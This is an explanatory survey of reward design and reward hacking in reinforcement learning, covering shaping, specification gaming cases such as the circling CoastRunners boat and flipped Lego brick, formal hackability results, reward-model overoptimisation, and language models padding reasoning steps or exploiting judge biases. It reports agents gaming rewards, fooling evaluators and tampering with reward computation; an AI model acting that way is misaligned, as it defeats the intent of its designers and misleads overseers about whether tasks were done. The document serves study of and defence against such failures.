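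Rewarding outcomes can also be enough to produce the intermediate behaviour. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), simulated robots with cameras learned to search for the ball, scramble for it and block shots. The reward had no term for finding the ball, but the robots searched for it because a robot that can't see the ball rarely scores.

Most practitioners still use shaping, and Knox found it in 13 of 19 published driving papers. One way to make it safer is to avoid positive shaping rewards. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a contest to make a simulated skeleton walk. One team used only penalties for shaping, because in trials with positive rewards the agent pursued what the team called "fake rewards". The team penalized straight knees, crossed legs and feet pointing in the wrong direction. It capped the sum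 of these penalties at −9, so walking at the correct speed, which was worth 10, always remained worthwhile.

This prevents an agent from collecting bonuses in a loop, but the penalties still favor a particular method. If the fastest gait used straighter knees, the penalties would lower its score. Penalties also create another loophole. If falling over ends the run and the agent expects a large enough penalty on every step, its best option is to fall immediately.

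Singh, Lewis and Barto argued the other side in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separate the designer's objective, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward the agent learns from, and ask which reward leads a particular learner to score highest on the objective. In one of their simulated worlds, the objective counted the time the agent spent not hungry. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different places. A learner with unlimited experience would work out that drinking makes eating possible, but an agent with a limited lifetime did better on the objective if its reward also favoured relief from thirst.

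Their argument is sound within limits. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or has little time to learn, may never discover why a useful step is useful. An extra reward can make up for that weakness, but it can become unnecessary or harmful when the learner improves. In the bicycle task, for example, researchers using newer algorithms about twenty years later trained a single agent to balance and reach the target without shaping, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model*. Singh, Lewis and Barto also found their rewards by automated search, scoring every candidate on the designer's objective, so their result doesn't support adding a plausible bonus by hand without measuring the objective separately.

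Knox lists shrinking the shaping reward to zero during training as a compromise. The agent gets help early on and finishes by learning from the task reward alone.

### Scores for steps of reasoning

The same question arises when a language model learns to solve mathematics problems. An *outcome reward* scores only the final answer. A *process reward* scores each step of the written solution, usually with a second model trained to judge steps, called a *process reward model*. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adds up the scores.

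Suppose the scoring model gives 0.9 to any clearly correct step, and a correct final answer adds 1. A correct five-step solution earns 5.5, but forty steps that restate the problem and confirm simple sums earn 36 without reaching an answer. Gao and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), where models raised their scores by writing correct but unnecessary steps.

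Averaging the step scores instead of summing them only partly fixes the problem. A solution with four steps at 0.9 and a doubtful one at 0.3 averages 0.78, and adding fifteen easy steps at 0.9 raises that to 0.87. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scored each solution by its weakest step, so padding could not raise the score. In their experiments, summing the step scores made training collapse almost from the start, while using the minimum matched the performance of training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps. Their best model also learned from checked answers on a tenth of the problems. Some check on the answer remains important because a model can still avoid weak steps by writing fewer steps.

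Gao and colleagues tried two other fixes. One caps the scores so that a good step earns nothing and a poor one loses reward, much like the penalties for the walking skeleton. The other rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up.

The potential theorem suggests scoring each step by how much it changes a potential, such as the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from the solution so far. Some of the methods Prakash and Buvanesh tested on their star-shaped graphs do this. Restating the problem doesn't change the chance, so it scores zero. A mistake that lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.2 scores -0.4, and a correction that restores it to 0.6 scores +0.4, so a model can't gain reward by making errors and fixing them.

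The potential must still be zero at the end. If a scoring model estimates the chance of success and the designer keeps its final estimate, a wrong solution that looks convincing can climb from 0.3 to 0.95 and earn 0.65. Setting the final potential to zero and adding the result of the answer check removes this reward. The step scores then add up to the same total for every answer to a given problem, because every answer starts from the same question. A method such as GRPO therefore learns nothing extra from them if it compares only the totals of whole answers. The scores help only if the learner credits each step with the rewards that come after it, which shows where a solution went right or wrong.

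Developers disagree about whether process rewards, which score intermediate steps, are worth using. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek tried a process reward model and abandoned it because reward hacking was inevitable in large-scale training and retraining the reward model took extra resources. Others have kept working on process rewards, as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) and *Progressive Point Matching* (2026). When the scores come from matching a reference trajectory, as in *Progressive Point Matching*, crediting each point only once caps the total reward, so repeating a step gains nothing.

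### Plotting both returns

A designer can check for problems before training by writing the task reward and the shaping reward as separate functions, then adding up the shaping rewards along a trajectory that ends in the state where it began. Without discounting, the sum should be zero, but on the simplified bicycle it is 60 points a lap. With discounting, the sum over any trajectory should equal γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which the designer can check on random runs with a few lines of code.

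Plotting the task return and the shaped return (the task reward plus the shaping reward) for the same attempts during training can reveal errors in the shaping code. If the shaping is potential-based, endings are handled correctly, and both returns use the learner's discount, they should differ by exactly the potential of the starting state. If the gap varies between attempts from the same start, the code has an error, perhaps a missing γ or a potential that isn't set to zero at the end.

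With any other shaping reward the gap can change, and the designer has to interpret the curves. A rising shaped return with a flat task return is normal early in training, since an agent usually learns to approach a goal before it learns to reach it. A shaped return that keeps rising while the task return falls is a bad sign. On the grid with 0.1 for each step closer, if an agent first learned the direct route and then discovered pacing, its shaped return would rise from 1.8 to 10 while its task return fell from 1 to 0. A direct run can earn at most 1.8, so an average shaped return above that means the agent is taking detours, even if the task return hasn't dropped yet.

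For a language model, the equivalent plot compares the share of correct final answers with the total step score on the same problems. Adding the average number of steps makes padding easy to spot, because solutions get longer and step scores rise without more correct answers.

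## Can reward be collected without doing the task?

The simulated bicycle circled because of a shaping reward that Randløv and Alstrøm had added as guidance. Leaving out all shaping does not prevent this kind of behaviour, because the rule that defines the task may itself measure something other than the task. Researchers collected cases of this from 2016 on, and by 2022 they had a formal account of when a reward can be free of loopholes.

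### A boat and a brick

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along it. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% higher on average than human players.

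In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), a simulated robot arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only the finished stack taught the arm nothing, so the researchers added rewards for earlier stages. At each step the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingertips at the brick, 0.25 for a brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for stacked bricks. They reasoned that a brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But while they were still designing these rewards, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, which raised that point without a grasp.

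In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) identify that point as the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick lies upside down. They write that a fuller description of the outcome would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. It is easy to forget one of these conditions.

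By then they had collected about 60 cases. Some came from bad shaping, some from incomplete descriptions of the outcome, as with the brick, and others from simulator bugs. One simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, presumably because it was rewarded for moving rather than for walking. The article also warns of agents that interfere with the reward, for example by taking over the computer that calculates it.

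The article classes the boat's targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI they were the game's own scoring system. Removing a shaping reward leaves the task's own reward in place, but removing the targets from CoastRunners would leave no reward, so the designer would have to write one for racing.

An odd solution isn't necessarily a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped brick with a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which surprised human experts and was pivotal in the game. The two cases differ only in whether the solution achieved what the designer intended.

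### Adding up a loop

A designer can check for one kind of loophole before any training by adding up the rewards from a sequence of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state. If the sum is positive, the agent can repeat the sequence and collect that reward as often as time allows.

To give the boat some round numbers, suppose that each target is worth 100 points and a lap of the lagoon takes 10 seconds. A full race takes 100 seconds and passes 25 targets. Each lap earns 300 points, so ten laps earn 3,000, while the race earns 2,500 in the same time. (These invented figures reproduce the 20% margin.)

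One possible repair is to reward the boat only once for each target. A lap would then return the boat to the same place but in a different state, because three targets would be gone, and the next lap would earn no reward. This works only if the state records which targets the boat has hit, since the state has to include everything that affects later rewards.

If no loop has a positive total reward, cutting the loops out of an undiscounted trajectory never lowers its return, so no trajectory can earn more than the best one that never repeats a state. In a small environment, the designer can check every loop at once by flipping the sign of every reward and running the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths and detects loops of negative length. In a large environment, the designer can search the training logs for states that nearly repeat and add up the rewards between them.

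A learner can get stuck in a loop that collects a small reward, even when doing the task would earn more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions earlier agents that did this in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

### Stalling and finishing

Standing still is the shortest loop, and many reward functions reward it. In the grid example, with its bonus of 0.02 per step, an agent earns 4.0 by idling for 200 steps but only 1.2 by reaching the goal in ten.

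For a bonus b per step, a goal reward R, a limit of H steps and a success that takes n steps, stalling pays better whenever

$$b(H-n) > R$$

With a goal reward of R = 1, a limit of H = 200 steps and n = 10 steps needed to reach the goal, stalling earns more than finishing for any per-step bonus above 1/190, or about 0.005. If the bonus is 0.02, raising the goal reward to 5 makes finishing in 10 steps better than stalling, with a return of 5.2 instead of 4.0. But the agent then earns the most, 9.0, by waiting and reaching the goal on the last step. It is safer to remove the bonus, or to keep giving it until step 200 whether or not the agent has finished. The second option adds 4.0 to every run, so the bonus doesn't affect how runs rank.

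Per-step bonuses are sometimes correct. In a standard exercise described by walkinglabs, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up, which is exactly the task. A bonus becomes risky when the task is to get somewhere. The walkinglabs chapter also describes the reward for Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, which gives 1 per step for staying healthy, plus the forward speed, minus a penalty for using the motors and a very small penalty for contact forces. A beginner that moves forward at a speed of 0.5 with a motor penalty of 0.8 earns only 0.7 per step, less than the roughly 1 per step it would earn by standing still.

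Popov and colleagues report that the Lego arm also stalled, sometimes holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. With 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25, or 0.25 per step. Suppose an attempt to stack takes ten steps without reward, after which success earns 1 per step and failure earns nothing more. The expected reward for trying is 90 times the chance of success, so trying is better only if the arm succeeds more than about 28% of the time. A skilled arm should stack, but an arm that succeeds one time in five earns more by holding the brick, so it never gets the practice. A comparison of the rewards for holding and stacking should therefore use the learner's current success rate as well as a perfect one.

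### Removing the bad part

When training produces bad behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the estimated return of the trajectory that contains it with that of the same trajectory, changed only enough to remove the behaviour. If the trajectory with the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

Suppose a boat circles the lagoon four times for 1,200 points and then finishes the race for another 2,500, scoring 3,700 in total. Without the laps it would score only 2,500, so the reward encourages circling. If the boat also burns for ten seconds but misses no targets, its score is the same as it would be without the fire. The reward doesn't discourage fires, so a designer who cares about them has to add a penalty. If the boat instead turned back during an ordinary race and missed three targets, it would score 2,200 rather than 2,500. The reward already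 discourages turning back, so the fault lies in the learning and it would be a mistake to change the reward.

The comparison also depends on what replaces the bad part of the behavior. If flipping the brick earns the arm the grasping reward for 100 steps, its return is 25. An untouched brick earns no grasping reward, so removing the flip lowers the return, but replacing it with a real grasp leaves the return at 25. The tie is still a loophole because flipping a brick is easier than holding it, and the learner will probably discover flipping sooner.

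The test can also expose milder faults. Knox and colleagues cite a racing agent that always tried to stay in the middle of the track because that earned it reward. Its designers acknowledged that this kept it from driving the best line. Moving off the centre line through one corner would save time but lower the agent's return.

### When two rewards can disagree

Each of these tests looks for two behaviours that the reward ranks in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a general definition. Write J₁ for a policy's expected return under one reward function and J₂ for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

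$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are *unhackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen even though its true reward is lower. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no gain in the kitchen can outweigh a loss in the other two rooms.

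This holds only if the robot always or never cleans a given room. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both the two-room proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

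Skalse and colleagues proved that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, only if the rewards are *equivalent* or one of them is *trivial*. Equivalent rewards rank all policies the same way, and a trivial reward gives every policy the same expected return. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or applying potential-based shaping yields an equivalent reward. If two rewards are not equivalent and neither is trivial, they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

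A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there multiplied by the policy's (discounted) number of visits. If we treat the visit counts as coordinates, each reward function has a single direction in which the return rises fastest. When two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. If their directions are the same, no such step exists, and the two reward functions rank policies the same way.

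The theorem still applies if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that act almost deterministically. The argument requires just a small region in which every slight change to a policy is allowed, and both sets contain one. A designer therefore can't avoid the theorem by assuming that the learner will be nearly optimal.

For any reward and any finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that an unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the original reward. They find one by gradually shifting the original reward toward one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, and stopping where the pair ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line.

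The finite case covers all deterministic policies in a finite environment, as well as an engineer choosing among a dozen finished controllers. It is less reassuring during training, because most current methods adjust action probabilities by small amounts and so move through the continuous set where the theorem applies.

### Stronger agents, worse results

The theorem shows that reversals exist, but not whether they occur in training. Pan and colleagues tested this by writing nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid). They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the one they had designated as true. They varied the agents' strength by changing the number of parameters in their neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

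A reward can be flawed because it gives a relevant outcome the wrong weight, measures the wrong concept, or measures the right thing over too narrow a scope.

| Error | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a merge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

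In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of those, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size. These counts don't measure how common loopholes are in practice, because the researchers chose the flaws. Only one case involved wrong scope, which is too few to compare with the other kinds of flaw.

In the traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others a little. Performance on the intended task dropped suddenly when larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road instead. Suppose nine cars drive at 25 metres per second and a tenth is waiting to join. If merging slows all ten to 22, the average is 22. If the tenth car stops for good, the average is 9 × 25 / 10 = 22.5, so the agent earns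 more reward even though that car never completes its trip.

Training time and control precision also affected the true reward, as network size did. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true one. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. Some Riverraid agents, rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

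Checking that the proxy and true rewards rise and fall together can miss such problems. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs per agent and found it was clearly positive in most cases, including cases where the true reward later fell. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, where it gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

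In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient with little money. This choice is open to objection, because many people would call the health measure the true one. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, each visit avoided pays for about 4,200 units. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator but reversed the roles, with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin.

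### Staying near familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues consider the 2022 definition too strict, since almost every proxy fails it. They note that designers usually choose a proxy because it matches the goal over some familiar range of behaviour. Among human drivers, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Their definition therefore uses a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary driving. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations that the base policy reaches. It is hackable if optimising it fully can produce a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

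This suggests penalising an agent for going where the base policy rarely goes. The table gives median true rewards from five training runs. Rewards for traffic and insulin are in thousands, and higher is better. The last row shows results for a small environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), where a robot should water tomatoes but also earns reward for standing in a spot from which they all look watered.

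| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did much worse than not training at all. Adding the penalty turned each loss into a gain, though the gain for COVID was small. These figures somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit in practice, because they come from the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer usually can't measure.

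The penalty also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and let χ² (chi-squared) measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. Write Δ for the gain in average reward over the base policy and σ for the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

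provided that the new policy does nothing the base policy never does. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. At χ² = 4, the bracket is 1 − 1.2, which is negative, and the guarantee is gone. The designer has to estimate r, since calculating it requires the true reward.

The penalty should apply to the states an agent reaches, because small differences in actions can add up. In the insulin task, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range over time.

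Other remedies also trade proxy reward for safety. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests an early-stopping rule that prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible proxies instead of one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy itself and proves that, under its assumptions, the repaired reward is no longer hackable as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

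A correct reward can still give the wrong ranking if the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* similarly proves that any two simulators that are neither trivial nor equivalent rank some pair of stochastic policies in opposite orders. The paper also bounds how serious these reversals can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator picks the wrong next state at most once in a thousand steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the simulator and reality can't rank two policies in opposite orders by margins that both exceed about 0.1. With a factor of 0.99, where the agent plans further ahead, the same small error rate raises that limit to about 10 out of 100.

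### Does the theorem make a checklist futile?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and cannot be safely optimised. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking an inevitable result of optimising a compressed version of what people want. If nearly every proxy is hackable, looking for faults might seem pointless.

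But the theorem only rules out a guarantee, and a designer can find and repair faults without one. The theorem also treats a proxy as hackable even if it reverses the true ranking of two policies only slightly. For the cleaning robot, whose true reward is 1 per room, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen is hackable. It ranks cleaning only the attic (proxy return 1) above cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic once in 200 (0.995), while the true returns are 1 and 1.005. Yet the policy with the highest proxy return cleans all three rooms. The proxy that rewards only the attic is also hackable, and a robot that maximises it may leave two rooms dirty.

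An unhackable proxy can be worse than a hackable one. For example, a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't, but the robot can earn the maximum reward without cleaning the kitchen. Asking which outcomes the reward leaves out would immediately reveal this omission.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Some reversals involve behaviour that no learner would come across. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, even if a policy that did so would rank low on dishwashing and high on what people want. They recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

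Checks like the loop sum and the stalling comparison can show that a loophole exists, but not that none does. They also depend on judging correctly whether the agent has succeeded, and a reward model or test suite that makes this judgement can have loopholes of its own. A pass applies only to the agent that the designer tested. The smaller traffic agents let their cars merge, and nothing in their behaviour suggested that larger agents would stop theirs on the slip road. The designer should therefore inspect new trajectories each time the network grows, the training lengthens or the controls become finer.

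## Should the reward be learned from judgements, and how far can it be pushed?

Nearly all the rewards so far were rules written by hand, and the flipped brick shows how easily such a rule can omit a condition. For some tasks nobody can write an adequate rule. Most people can tell whether a simulated robot has done a good backflip, but few could define one in terms of joint angles and speeds. A designer can instead collect people's judgements, train a *reward model* to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward.

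### Learning from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. A neural network predicted a reward and was continually updated to fit the latest comparisons, while the agent trained on that predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a much less elegant backflip.

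To turn choices into numbers, they used the Bradley–Terry model. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of two clips. The model's probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If the totals are 3 and 2, the model gives the first clip a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Training then corrects the totals in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected clip, which is 0.27 if the person picks the first clip and 0.73 if they pick the second. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however far apart the totals are.

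Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding 5 to both leaves the probability at 0.73. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore can't show whether an ordinary step should earn slightly more or slightly less than zero. On the grid, that choice determined whether wandering was better than arriving. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem because none of their runs could end early. A designer whose runs can end early has to set the reward for an ordinary step in some other way.

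A reward model also learns people's mistakes. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that should have grasped an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators approved, so even a perfect model of their judgements would have rewarded the trick. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

### Learning, writing or repairing

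A written rule is better when somebody can state the outcome and a program can measure it, such as reaching a corner of a grid. Learning the reward in such a case adds errors for no benefit. On several Atari games, Christiano and colleagues' agent learned less from 5,500 human comparisons than from the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent trained on comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A learned reward makes sense when people can recognise good behaviour but can't specify it.

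Designers can also combine a written reward with a learned one. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the designer writes a reward and trains an agent on it. People then compare that agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers, and a neural network learns a correction to add to the written reward. If the written reward already ranks a pair as people do, training keeps the correction near zero. If the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse trajectory over raising it for the better one, because most loopholes are behaviours that the written reward scores too highly. In CoastRunners, for example, it would reduce the boat's reward for circling.

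On four of the simulated tasks described earlier (traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin and tomatoes), repair matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. This held even when the reference policy acted at random. But the comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, so the experiments didn't test blind spots like the one the robot hand exploited. Longer training on the repaired insulin reward also eventually made the policy worse.

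### The rise and fall of the true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far a learned reward can be optimised before the results get worse. Doing this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on most of those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked its answers with the gold one.

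They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. They measured how far each method had moved the policy using the *KL divergence*, which is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, averaged over the new policy's outputs. A KL of 4 means that a typical output is about e⁴, or 55, times as likely as before. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is ln n − (n−1)/n.

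Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that these curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the small model's errors undo the benefit. Each method has its own values of α and β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. It returns to zero at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. The small reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't show the decline.

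Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Many developers penalise KL during training to keep the policy close to its starting point. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping early, halting the policy sooner on the same curve without raising the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

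*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

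$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the KL the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%.

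Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the best gain closely followed the predicted square root of ln M. For their smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and have not yet tested the rule on policies trained by reinforcement learning or on human preferences.

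### How a correlation disappears

Gao and colleagues point out that random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the decline they saw in the true score, so some other kind of error must be involved. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of the reward model's score then brings half a point of true score on average, so the true score rises more slowly but never falls.

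Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy requires it to correlate with the true reward only over ordinary behaviour, so a reward model that meets the definition may still be badly wrong about rare behaviour. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 of a model's ordinary answers have a true reward of either +1 or −1, equally often, and that the reward model scores all of these correctly. The remaining answer has a flaw, and the reward model gives it +3 when its true reward is −3. Over ordinary answers, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.98. A designer who reads 100 random answers has about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. But best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 picks a flawed answer 63% of the time, and a policy that fully optimises the reward model always gives one.

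A correlation averages over the policy's usual behaviour, so it hardly reflects rare behaviour. Optimisation makes rare behaviour common if it scores highly, and the old correlation then no longer describes what the policy does.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested this on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. Optimising the proxy without a penalty cut the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. With a KL penalty the true score rose to 16.81, and with their χ² penalty to 16.94. These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, since stopping before the true score declines makes a large difference. The χ² penalty penalises rare outputs much more heavily. For an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely, KL counts the logarithm of that ratio, 6.9, while χ² counts the ratio minus one, 999.

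*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* takes the same idea further by assuming the worst. Among all the rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under ordinary behaviour, it finds the one that would be worst for the current policy, and trains the policy to do well even on that. If we measure rewards in standard deviations from the ordinary average, and the policy raises the proxy by g, its gain under the worst such reward is

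$$r\,g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2 - g^2)}$$

In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guaranteed a gain of 0.5 standard deviations. The exact worst case is a gain of 0.8, because a policy that moves only as far as it must to raise the proxy cannot also cause hidden harm. At χ² = 4 the worst case is a loss of about 0.24, so neither formula guarantees an improvement.

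Across five tasks, policies trained this way had the best worst-case scores, as expected since they were trained for them, and stayed competitive on the true reward. The designer still has to choose r. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' choice of penalty, this selection doesn't use the true reward.

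### Judges and checklists

By 2026 many developers had replaced the reward model with a general language model that grades answers, called a judge. For questions with no single right answer, such as medical advice, the judge often uses a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted criteria. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus noise plus bias, such as a bias towards long or flattering answers. Training can raise the score by increasing the bias term without improving the answer's quality.

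Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated faults in the judge from faults in the rubric. They trained models with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models from different companies grade the same answers on the same criteria. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three graders. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

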